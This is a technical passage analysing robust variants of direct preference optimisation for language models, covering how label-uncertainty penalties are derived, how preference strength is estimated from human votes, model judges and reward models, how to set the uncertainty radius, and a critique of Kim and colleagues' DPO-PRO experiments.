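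A different uncertainty set leads to a *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) term, which raises the probability of chosen example responses. Zhihan Liu and co-authors derived it in 2024 in a paper subtitled *Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*. Their adversary can choose any reward function but pays for fitting the preference data badly. For a single prompt, with $\mathcal L(r)$ as the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward $r$, the problem is

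$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

The positive number $\eta$ controls how freely the adversary can depart from the best fit. The baseline distribution $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is needed because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount and still fit the comparisons equally well.

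Now exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the model responds to a fixed reward. The best model $\pi_r$ is the one behind DPO, for which $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The expected reward minus the KL penalty then equals $\beta\log Z$. Subtracting the baseline's expected reward cancels $\log Z$ and leaves

$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_r(y)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

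The remaining problem is to minimise the DPO loss plus $\eta\beta$ times the SFT loss on responses from the baseline. For a given model, the worst-case reward objective and the DPO loss with an SFT term are different functions. They lead to the same solution only if exchanging the maximum and minimum leaves the value unchanged, which is not guaranteed in general for a neural network. The constant $\eta$ replaces a fixed limit on how badly the reward may fit, so the size of the uncertainty set is known only after training.

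Unlike a penalty on $|m|$, the supervised term discourages lowering the probabilities of both responses together. If both fall tenfold, the SFT loss on either response rises by 2.30. The term's effect on confidence depends on the baseline, for which Liu and co-authors use the dataset's preferred responses in training. With only two possible responses, this term pushes the probability of the preferred one towards 1, as the hard label does.

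A baseline that gives both responses equally often has the opposite effect. If the reference model also gives each half the time, the added term is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}|m|+\eta\beta\log\big(1+e^{-|m|/\beta}\big),$$

a rounded penalty on the margin. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best margin for a hard label is 2.20, the same as under a label-flip radius of 0.1. Uncertainty about the reward can therefore produce a penalty on confidence, but the choice of baseline decides whether it does.

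The table sets these methods beside one another. The last column compares each penalty with the worst case it comes from.

| Method | What may change | Added to the nominal objective | Relation to the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Weights of recorded examples | About $\sqrt{2\rho V}$, or $V/(2\tau)$ at a fixed temperature | Small-radius approximation; remapping from $\rho$ to $\tau$ |
| Total-variation DPO | Weights of recorded examples | $\rho(L_{\max}-L_{\text{low}})$ | Identity on the full dataset, not in batches |
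| WDPO | Text and labels | $\rho$ times the root mean square gradient | Small-radius approximation |
| Dr. DPO | Weights, in the model's favour | About $-V/(2b)$ | None, because it uses the best case |
| TPO, prompts | Prompt embeddings | No simple formula | Identity until $\gamma$ is fixed |
| TPO, groups | Group shares | $\rho$ times the range of group losses | Identity for a small radius |
| KL penalty in RLHF | Rewards | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Identity |
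| DPO with an SFT term | Reward function | $\eta\beta$ times the SFT loss | Same solution if the maximum and minimum can be exchanged |

### What should be uncertain

Kim and colleagues protect only the labels because developers control the prompts and responses. They expect uncertainty about the prompts and responses to shrink as the dataset grows. Some developers also generate new responses during training, which keeps the pairs up to date. An adversary that can change the whole dataset may put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur, which slows the model's improvement on the data that actually occurs.

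Part of this argument holds exactly. If the dataset stores votes separately and both sets use chi-squared divergence with the same radius, the joint set contains every distribution in the label-only set, so its penalty is at least as large. Even when every pair's label probabilities change by the full radius, the joint distribution changes by the average of the pairs' divergences, which is still within the radius.

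However, the difference may be modest. If half the pairs have a preference strength of 0.6 and half 0.95, and the model predicts both correctly, then at a radius of 0.1 the label-only penalty is 0.133 and the joint penalty is 0.168. Part of the excess comes from the difference in expected loss between the two kinds of pair, which is unrelated to label errors. A joint radius of 0.063 would give the same penalty as the label-only set at 0.1, so calling one set less conservative means little until the developer has chosen both radii.

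The complaint about improbable prompts also applies more to Wasserstein balls than to KL balls. A KL ball around a finite dataset can only reweight the prompts already in it, though it can give a rare one a large weight. A Wasserstein ball can also add new prompts, including embeddings that correspond to no real text.

The main reply to Kim and colleagues is that prompts shift too. Mandal and colleagues consider models that developers train on one set of tasks and use on others, and Jian and Yang point to changes across domains and over time. Collecting more prompts from the same pool reduces sampling error but does not bring the pool closer to what users will ask. A label-only set does not protect against this shift, however accurately the developer measures $q$.

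Changing the whole dataset does not automatically protect against changed preferences either. In Xu and colleagues' motivating example, most people in the training population prefer one completion, while most in the test population prefer the other. If each pair appears once, with a hard label, KLDPO cannot reverse that label and can only give more weight to other examples that happened to record the minority's view. A total variation ball around each label represents the reversal directly.

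TPO covers both kinds of change, but it keeps the response pairs fixed because they come from an existing dataset. After training, the model writes different responses, and the preference data may contain little information about them. Online methods such as the one Li and colleagues study address this by comparing the model's own responses. Combining all these kinds of uncertainty would require a separate radius for each, and the radii in TPO already measure different things. The label radius is a probability of error, the prompt radius is a squared distance between embeddings, and the group radius is a share of the population.

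## Measuring preference strength and setting the radius

Every version of the penalty starts from an estimate of $q$, so an error in that estimate changes which pairs the penalty restrains. If people are nearly split on a pair but the estimate is 0.98, the chi-squared penalty almost disappears on that pair, where it is needed most. Kim and colleagues list averaged votes, model judges and reward models as sources of $q$, but these measure different things.

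### Votes from several people

If $k$ of $n$ annotators prefer the first response, the natural estimate of the true preference $p$ is $q=k/n$. It has no systematic error if the annotators are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter and they vote independently. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The estimate is also coarse when there are few votes. For example, MultiPref has four annotators per pair, so apart from ties $q$ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

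Discarding ties or high-disagreement pairs can make $q$ too extreme. If three annotators call a pair a tie and the fourth prefers the first response, counting each tie as half a vote gives 0.625, but dropping the ties gives 1. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, which they restored for their study. A developer who estimates typical preference strength from a dataset filtered this way will overstate it.

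Annotator agreement differs greatly between tasks, so there is no standard value to assume. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators assessed 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. Kappa and correlation are different measures, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

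### Repeated answers from a model judge

A model judge is a language model prompted to compare two responses. A developer can ask it the same question ten times, with random sampling, and use the share of answers that favour the first response as $q$. This share estimates the probability that this particular judge picks the first response. Ten identical answers show that the judge is consistent, but people might still be evenly split between the two responses.

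Asking more often therefore removes only part of the error. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 1,000 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged each pair ten times, prompted each time with a randomly chosen persona, and the resulting share was the target for smaller judges. Gemma-2-9B's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.140 with ten answers per pair and 0.137 with thirty. Because the target is another model playing different people, these figures do not measure agreement with a human population.

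Switching judges can change a verdict more often than asking the same judge again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Repetition also fails to remove some errors, such as position bias. Suppose a judge picks the first response 80% of the time when the two are equally good. Repeated queries in one order give $q=0.8$, while averaging over both orders gives the correct 0.5. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B favoured the same response in both orders on only 50% of pairs when it stated a probability without reasoning first.

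The spread of a judge's answers is also a poor guide to human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two on 961 items from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with several human judgements each, and found weak correlations in most settings and none in one. Even a strong correlation would not be enough because, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out, preferences of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used judge prompt led to a clear winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73.1% of those where they agreed.

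Polling several different models may work better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models agreed with a held-out human coder on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of texts that divided people. That study covered text labelling, so whether the same pattern holds for preferences would need to be checked.

### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

If the judge answers with a single letter, the developer can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one. When the judge answers immediately, the rescaled probability of "A" equals the share of "A" among the "A" and "B" answers that repeated queries would approach at a sampling temperature of 1. One query then replaces hundreds, but the result has the same systematic errors. When the judge reasons first, the token probabilities apply only to answers given after that particular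 reasoning, which may already have determined the answer.

These probabilities can be far too extreme. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared them with the reference labels for 490 pairs. When the token probability of the first response was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but the first response was better only 61% of the time. When the judge stated a probability as a number instead, the probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and the first response was better 76% of the time. Across five ranges, weighted equally regardless of how many pairs each contained, the average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. In one range, though, the stated probabilities averaged 0.69 while the first response was better only 46% of the time.

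With $q=0.98$ and a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the penalty is too weak to offset an error of this size. The robust best margin is 2.68, whereas the log-odds of 0.61 are 0.45. Including 0.61 in the uncertainty set would require a radius of about 7, so correcting $q$ makes more sense.

*Temperature scaling* is the simplest correction. It divides the log-odds by a constant that the developer fits on held-out data, which changes the judge's confidence but not its choice. The table gives the calibration errors that Li and colleagues found.

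| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 30 answers | 0.137 | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Stated probability, without reasoning | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Stated probability, after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.153 |

They also trained judges to state better probabilities. With the total fixed at 50,000 verdicts, training on 50,000 pairs with one verdict each worked better than 5,000 pairs with ten each. For Gemma, the average squared error against the target was 0.076 with single verdicts, 0.097 with ten verdicts per pair and 0.084 with temperature scaling alone. So a developer who plans to predict $q$ with a model may do better to collect more pairs rather than more votes per pair, as long as some pairs have enough votes to check the predictions.

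A developer has to check the calibration of a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence separately. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

### Numerical ratings

Annotators or judges can also rate each response on its own, and the difference between the two ratings indicates preference strength. Coarse ratings hide many preferences. Landesberg's judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave equal ratings in 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates, while the reference scores were equal in only 16.1%. In a separate test, 3,662 pairs had equal ratings from the judge but different reference scores. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare those responses directly, it picked a winner in nearly all pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

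Equal ratings give $q=0.5$, so the robust loss pulls the margin to zero on pairs where the judge could have detected a difference. This error is the opposite of the one token probabilities cause, and a larger radius would make it worse.

A rating difference must also be converted into a probability, since two points on a ten-point scale are not two units of log-odds. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) averages the difference over both presentation orders, multiplies it by a slope fitted to human choices, and then applies the sigmoid. The fit leaves out human ties. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side would usually flatten the slope and so weaken the estimated preferences.

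Other methods put the rating difference directly into the loss. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose a loss that, for a rating difference $\Delta$ in favour of the labelled winner, is

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(\Delta-m)^2}{2v}.$$

The constant $v$ is the assumed variance of the rating error, so a larger $v$ means less trust in the ratings. With $\Delta=0.405$, the best margin is 0.44 at $v=0.1$, 0.73 at $v=1$ and 1.81 at $v=10$. Less trust in the measurement therefore raises the margin in this loss but lowers it in DPO-PRO, because when the measurement has no weight, this loss uses a hard label and DPO-PRO uses an even split. Viano and colleagues tried five values of $v$ on one model and reused the best value on two other models of similar size.

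### Reward-model scores

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a reward model's scores for two responses into a preference probability, $q=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. This is convenient because the model has already been trained on many comparisons, but the accuracy of the probability for any one pair depends on how well a single score per response can describe people's preferences.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) recounts a proof by Siththaranjan and co-authors about preferences that depend on something the model cannot observe, such as who is judging. If training draws pairs uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average probability of winning. The fitted probabilities for individual pairs can still be wrong. Suppose again that people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.6. Even with unlimited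 data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.57 for the first two comparisons and 0.63 for the third.

The more serious problem is that reward differences barely reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small differences identify divisive pairs, meaning those on which annotators held strong opposing preferences. They measured how often a randomly chosen divisive pair had a smaller difference than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one of those public models, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, gave an average probability of 0.76 to the response it scored higher. Models that predicted a whole distribution of ratings did better, scoring up to 0.65.

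Afzali and colleagues turn a weak model's scores into confidence weights in this way and call the weights well calibrated. Their derivation shows that the weights lie between 0 and 1, but not that they are calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models on sets of four responses with one correct answer, so good calibration there means that a model's confidence matches how often it finds that answer. Such calibration does not show how people would divide over two acceptable responses.

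### The radius as a confidence interval

For human votes, the chi-squared radius has a direct statistical meaning. The textbook confidence interval for a proportion, the *Wald interval*, extends $z$ estimated standard errors on either side of the observed share:

$$|p-q|\le z\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives $(p-q)^2\le\frac{z^2}{n}\,q(1-q)$, which is the chi-squared ball with

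$$\rho=\frac{z^2}{n}.$$

With ten votes per pair, a radius of 0.1 therefore corresponds to one standard error, or a nominal confidence level of 68%. A 95% interval ($z=1.96$) would need a radius of 0.38. Kim and colleagues used ten queries per pair and a radius of 0.1 in their public health test, although they did not derive the radius this way. Because the ten answers came from one judge, the interval covers only the random variation in that judge's answers.

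DPO-PRO uses one radius for every pair, regardless of how many votes support each estimate. One vote out of two and 50 out of 100 both give $q=0.5$ and receive the same penalty, although their standard errors are 0.35 and 0.05. The best margin is zero for both pairs, and the kink at zero resists the influence of other pairs equally strongly in both cases.

Using the same radius for every pair also distorts the best margin when votes are uneven, because it ignores the number of votes. Three votes out of four and 75 out of 100 both give $q=0.75$, so a radius of 0.1 gives both a best margin of 0.46. Setting $\rho=1/n$ for each pair, where $n$ is its number of votes, gives a best margin of 0.13 for the four votes and 0.88 for the hundred. This adds no computation, because the worst case is already found separately for each pair.

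### Unanimous votes

The Wald interval fails when everyone agrees. Three votes out of three give $q=1$, where the chi-squared penalty vanishes and no finite margin is best. Yet three votes are weak evidence, since they would all agree 28% of the time even if people were split 60 to 40. With $\rho=1/3$, the best margin for a two-to-one vote is zero, and changing the dissenting vote moves it to infinity.

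More votes reduce the problem slowly. If 95% of people prefer the first response, ten votes are unanimous 60% of the time. Across all samples of ten votes, the one-standard-error Wald interval contains the true value only 32% of the time, compared with its nominal 68%.

The cause is that the Wald interval estimates the standard error from $q$ itself. The *Wilson interval* instead keeps every $p$ for which the observed share would lie within $z$ standard errors, computed from that $p$:

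$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,p(1-p).$$

This is the chi-squared ball with its two arguments reversed. Solving the quadratic gives the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{q+\rho/2\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)+\rho^2/4}}{1+\rho}.$$

The penalty is again the distance from $q$ to the relevant end, times $|m|$. For six votes out of ten at $\rho=0.1$, the Wilson interval runs from 0.443 to 0.739, close to the Wald interval of 0.445 to 0.755. For a unanimous vote, the lower end is

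$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}=\frac{n}{n+z^2},$$

and the best margin is $\log(n/z^2)$. With three votes and $z=1$, the lower end is 0.75 and the best margin is $\log3$, or 1.10.

Smoothing the label by $\varepsilon$ first, as Kim and colleagues suggest, also gives a finite margin, but the votes do not determine $\varepsilon$. For three unanimous votes, the best margin is 0.98 with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2.63 with $\varepsilon=0.01$. A fixed $\varepsilon$ also limits confidence even where the evidence is strong. The table shows best margins at one standard error, $\rho=1/n$, with smoothing applied only to unanimous votes.

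| Votes for the first response | Chi-squared | Chi-squared after smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | No finite value | 1.01 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | No finite value | 1.54 | 1.10 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 10 of 10 | No finite value | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 100 of 100 | No finite value | 2.56 | 4.61 |

The two repairs are related because the Wilson interval includes a form of smoothing. Its midpoint is $(k+z^2/2)/(n+z^2)$, the share after adding $z^2/2$ imaginary votes to each side. The effect of this smoothing fades as real votes accumulate.

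As the first row shows, the Wilson interval for a single vote includes an even split at one standard error, so a dataset with one vote per pair would leave every best margin at zero. Setting $z=0.5$ raises the best margin for a single vote to 1.39, but $z$ then reflects how cautious the developer chooses to be and is no longer a meaningful confidence level. For a hard label, the Wilson interval is the same set as a label-flip ball of radius $\rho/(1+\rho)$, so a developer with single votes might as well choose a flip rate directly.

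### Checks before and after training

The checks need a few hundred held-out pairs, each with at least two independent votes from the people whose preferences the model should reflect. Verdicts from the judge that supplied $q$ cannot replace these votes, because they would repeat the judge's errors. A sign of this mistake is a gain that appears when the judge compares the responses but not when people do.

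The first step is to estimate $q$ in both presentation orders and test it on the held-out votes. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for judge scores. It splits the human votes into five parts, fits an intercept and a slope on four of them, and measures the log loss on the fifth:

$$\hat p=\sigma\big(\alpha_0+\alpha_1(s_1-s_2)\big),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two responses. For a source that already gives probabilities, the log-odds of $q$ can replace the score difference. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 then mean that $q$ needs no correction. A slope below 1 means that $q$ is too extreme. In Landesberg's data, the two outermost ranges of token probability imply a slope of about 0.17. If the developer skips this correction, most pairs have $q$ near 0 or 1, the average penalty is tiny and changing the radius hardly affects training. Position bias has its own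 symptom. The average $q$ differs from 0.5 even though the order of the responses is random.

Good calibration does not mean that $q$ is right for each pair. If the true preferences are 0.5 on half the pairs and 0.9 on the rest, a judge that gives 0.7 to all of them is perfectly calibrated but wrong by 0.2 every time. Two votes per pair reveal this. Write each vote as $v=1$ for the first response and $v=0$ for the second. Since the votes are independent given the pair,

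$$\mathbb E\big[(v_1-q)(v_2-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

Averaging the product over pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of $q$, excluding the sampling noise of the votes. In this example the average is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.01 for 500 pairs. Dividing this average by the average of $q(1-q)$ gives a radius of 0.19, which makes the typical error equal to the half-width of the interval.

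For averaged human votes, a radius of $z^2/n$ covers the sampling error, preferably with the Wilson interval. For judges and reward models, the radius should come from the measured error, because the number of queries is not a substitute for $n$. If a developer uses $z^2/n$ with a thousand judge queries, the radius is near zero and the trained model becomes confident in whatever the judge favours.

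Either radius describes the error in $q$, but it may not give the best model. In the example above, a radius of 0.19 lowers the target from 0.7 to 0.5, although 0.7 is the best single prediction for those pairs. It is therefore worth training with several radii, including zero, and comparing the ordinary log loss of $\sigma(m)$ on the held-out votes. The robust loss is unsuitable for this comparison because it rises with the radius for any fixed model, so selecting on it will always favour a radius of zero.

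Before training, the developer should also count the pairs whose $q$ lies in the zero-target range. With three votes per pair and $\rho=1/3$, every two-to-one vote falls inside the range and every unanimous vote has no chi-squared penalty. The method then discourages any preference on the divided pairs and places no limit on the others, so it acts more like a filter for unanimity than a graded penalty on confidence. If a very large share of pairs lies in the range, most margins stay near zero during training and the loss stays near 0.693, its value at the reference model.

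The last comparison is between the trained models and the reference model, on the same prompts and with the same judges. A model that has barely moved from the reference will give similar results however many labels are wrong, and a developer who compares only trained models could mistake this for robustness. If the robust model is stable under label noise but no better than the reference, the radius is too large or the estimates of $q$ are too close to 0.5.

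## What the experiments show

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO in two papers and got conflicting results on the effect of label noise. Every method did worse at higher noise levels in the workshop paper *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, but nearly the same test showed the opposite trend in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

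### The workshop test on UltraFeedback

Both papers use UltraFeedback and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained it on example responses for two passes through the data and then on preferences for one. They took the true preference for each pair, $q^*$, from the scores of Eurus, a reward model with seven billion parameters, using the Bradley–Terry formula. To simulate noise, they mixed each preference with its opposite:

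$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q^*+\alpha\,(1-q^*)=\alpha+(1-2\alpha)\,q^*.$$

The workshop paper used flip rates $\alpha$ of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Each trained model then answered a set of evaluation prompts. The table gives two win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, in percent. One is how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher, and the other is how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, chose that answer.

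| Method | Reward model, $\alpha=0$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judge, $\alpha=0$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

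On the reward-model measures, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat every DPO-PRO setting at a flip rate of 0.3, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms the baselines at all noise levels. The average reward at that rate is 729 for DPO, 754 for Dr. DPO and at most 713 for DPO-PRO. Without noise, DPO-PRO beats the baselines with the two smaller radii and trails them with the largest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DPO-PRO's results are weaker under the judge. Both baselines lead on the judge's scores at flip rates of 0 and 0.3.

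These win rates have no standard errors. If the evaluation used 2,000 prompts, as in the conference paper, the difference between two win rates near 28% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The results at 0.3 therefore don't establish that DPO-PRO is worse, but they don't support the claim that it is better either.

Kim and colleagues observe that larger radii give more stable performance. When the flip rate rises from 0 to 0.6, the reward-model win rate falls by 8.0 points for DPO and by 3.1 for DPO-PRO at the largest radius. At the two smaller radii it falls by 8.1 and 10.5 points, so only the largest radius is more stable than DPO. All three radii beat both baselines on both measures only at a flip rate of 0.6.

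### Why DPO-PRO leads at a flip rate of 0.6

At this flip rate the labels are wrong more often than right. The mixture becomes $0.6-0.2\,q^*$, so a pair with a true preference of 0.95 enters training with a preference of 0.41. Every pair's training preference falls between 0.4 and 0.6, and it favours the wrong response unless the true preference is evenly split.

At a radius of 0.1, the zero-target range of 0.349 to 0.651 contains all of these values. The robust loss on every pair is then smallest at a margin of zero, so leaving the model at the reference minimises it. This result is calculated from the loss, not measured on the trained model, but it holds whatever the true preferences were. Any radius above 0.042 would have the same effect.

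The next table gives the best margins for a pair with a true preference of 0.95, assuming the model can fit it exactly.

| Loss | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label DPO | 2.94 | 0.75 | −0.36 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 2.59 | 0.57 | −0.18 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 2.34 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0 |

At a flip rate of 0.6, the margin is on the wrong side of zero. A larger radius moves it closer to zero, and the reward-model win rate rises as the radius grows, from 22.02 to 23.21 to 24.06. At the lower flip rates, the margin is on the right side, and a larger radius lowers both the margin and the win rate. The judge's results fit this pattern less well.

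If the model trained at the largest radius did stay near the reference model, the reference model's win rate was about 24%, and DPO, at 21.77%, did worse than no preference training. The tables do not include the reference model, so they cannot confirm this. Evaluating it as well would have shown whether DPO-PRO learned anything from the reversed labels or only stayed near the reference.

The uncertainty set does not explain the lead either. For a pair recorded at 0.41, the set runs from 0.25 to 0.57, which excludes the true preference of 0.95. A developer who suspected that most labels were wrong would also do better to reverse them all, changing a flip rate of 0.6 to 0.4.

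### What flipping does to a soft label

At flip rates below 0.5, the mixture moves $q$ closer to 0.5 than the true preference is, without changing which response is preferred. The penalty then moves the target further in the same direction. For the pair with a true preference of 0.95, a flip rate of 0.3 gives $q_\alpha=0.68$. Predicting 0.68 has an expected loss of 0.42 under the true preference, while predicting the robust target of 0.53, at a radius of 0.1, has an expected loss of 0.64.

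The mixture also loses no information, because anyone who knew the flip rate could recover every true preference with the noise-correction formula. DPO-PRO does not take the flip rate as an input, but it does take the exact value of $q_\alpha$ for every pair, which a developer with one vote per pair would not have.

Ordinary DPO received less information than DPO-PRO. In the conference paper, Kim and colleagues describe DPO-PRO with a radius of zero as DPO with soft labels instead of binary ones, so their DPO baseline used hard labels. They probably drew or flipped these labels at random. If they had given each pair its more likely label, the training data would have been identical at flip rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, but DPO's results differ greatly between those rates. DPO was therefore trained on some false labels, while DPO-PRO was trained on preferences that were too weak but always favoured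 the correct response.

At the lower flip rates, the number of pairs in the zero-target range depends on how strong the true preferences are. At a flip rate of 0.3 and a radius of 0.1, the range covers true preferences from 0.12 to 0.88. The standard errors in the conference paper imply that rewards vary between answers with a standard deviation of about 1,500. Differences on that scale would make nearly every $q^*$ equal to 0 or 1, and the chi-squared penalty would vanish when there is no noise. But in the workshop results, changing the radius moved the noiseless win rate by more than five points, so Kim and colleagues presumably rescaled the rewards first, though neither paper states the scale.

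### The conference results and their opposite trend

The conference paper uses flip rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and a single radius of 0.1. It adds rDPO as a baseline and repeats the test on Llama 3 8B. The table gives reward-model win rates in percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 over 2,000 prompts.

| Method | Phi-3-mini, $\alpha=0$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | Llama 3 8B, $\alpha=0$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
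| DPO | 14.2 | 17.9 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 22.1 | 25.8 |
| rDPO | 10.8 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 14.0 | 17.1 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0$ | 15.3 | 18.6 | 21.1 | – | – | – |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 17.7 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 23.7 | 28.9 |

DPO-PRO leads in five of the six columns, and Dr. DPO leads on Llama 3 at a flip rate of 0.1. On Phi-3-mini, DPO-PRO's lead over ordinary DPO is 3.5 points without noise, or about three standard errors of the difference. At a flip rate of 0.3, the lead is 1.2 points, or less than one standard error. The standard errors account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for variation between training runs.

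The row with a radius of zero separates the effects of DPO-PRO's two changes to DPO, soft labels and the penalty. Without noise, soft labels account for 1.1 points of the improvement on Phi-3-mini and the penalty for 2.4. At a flip rate of 0.3, soft labels lower the win rate by 0.4 points and the penalty raises it by 1.6. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that the penalty helps beyond what soft labels do, although each difference is at most about two standard errors.

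Noise improved every method, which surprised Kim and colleagues. They suggest that DPO had been fitting accidental patterns in the training data and that noise acted as regularisation. The soft-label row supports a version of this explanation. Flipping does not reverse any soft label at these rates, so the usual effects of false labels cannot explain the rise from 15.3 to 21.1. For a pair with a true preference of 0.95, flipping lowers the best margin from 2.94 to 0.75. Smaller margins therefore seem to have helped on this benchmark, and the penalty also shrinks them.

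That would explain why DPO-PRO does well here without noise, but it weakens the case that the method protects against noise. Ordinary DPO with 30% of its labels flipped reached 21.5%, more than DPO-PRO reached with clean labels. If large margins were the problem, label smoothing, a larger $\beta$ or a shorter run might have fixed it as well as the robust loss did. Label smoothing would have been the most informative comparison, because it also limits the margin but does not adapt to $q$.

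In the workshop paper, the same change in the soft labels instead lowered DPO-PRO's win rate from 32.56 to 27.76 at the smallest radius. DPO's win rate without noise was 29.80, about twice the 14.2 in the conference paper. The two papers list the same learning rate, $\beta$ and number of training passes for UltraFeedback, and neither explains why their results differ, so we can't yet tell whether limiting confidence helps on this dataset.

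The conference paper also tests a second kind of noise, which moves each preference towards the opposite side by a random amount between 0 and $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.3$, a preference of 0.9 becomes a value between 0.6 and 0.9, while a preference of 0.6 falls below 0.5 two times out of three. Weak preferences are therefore the most likely to be reversed, which is the case the penalty is meant for. DPO-PRO reached a win rate of 22.8% and DPO 17.7%, the largest lead on UltraFeedback in either paper. However, DPO-PRO again did better with noise than without it (22.8% against 17.7%), so part of its lead probably comes from smaller margins in general.

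### The maternal-health task

The public health test uses data from a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. In the simulation, staff can call 210 of 2,100 women each week, and the language model writes a reward function that determines whom they call. Kim and colleagues collected 190 instructions about whom to favour, generated 20 reward functions for each, and sampled 50 pairs from each group of 20. GPT-4o-mini compared every pair ten times, given the outcomes of the resulting calling policies, which produced 9,500 soft labels.

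The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these labels at a radius of 0.1. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy from each model's reward function with the policy from a reward function in the training data. The win rates are percentages, with standard errors of about two percentage points.

| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

There is no result at a flip rate of 0.6. The workshop paper labels the second row "low noise", but the conference paper labels the same numbers "high noise".

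DPO-PRO leads by 18.9 points when the labels are noisy but trails by 19.7 points when they are clean, so a developer choosing between the methods would need to know how noisy the labels are. At a flip rate of 0.3, DPO-PRO did best in five of eight instruction categories.

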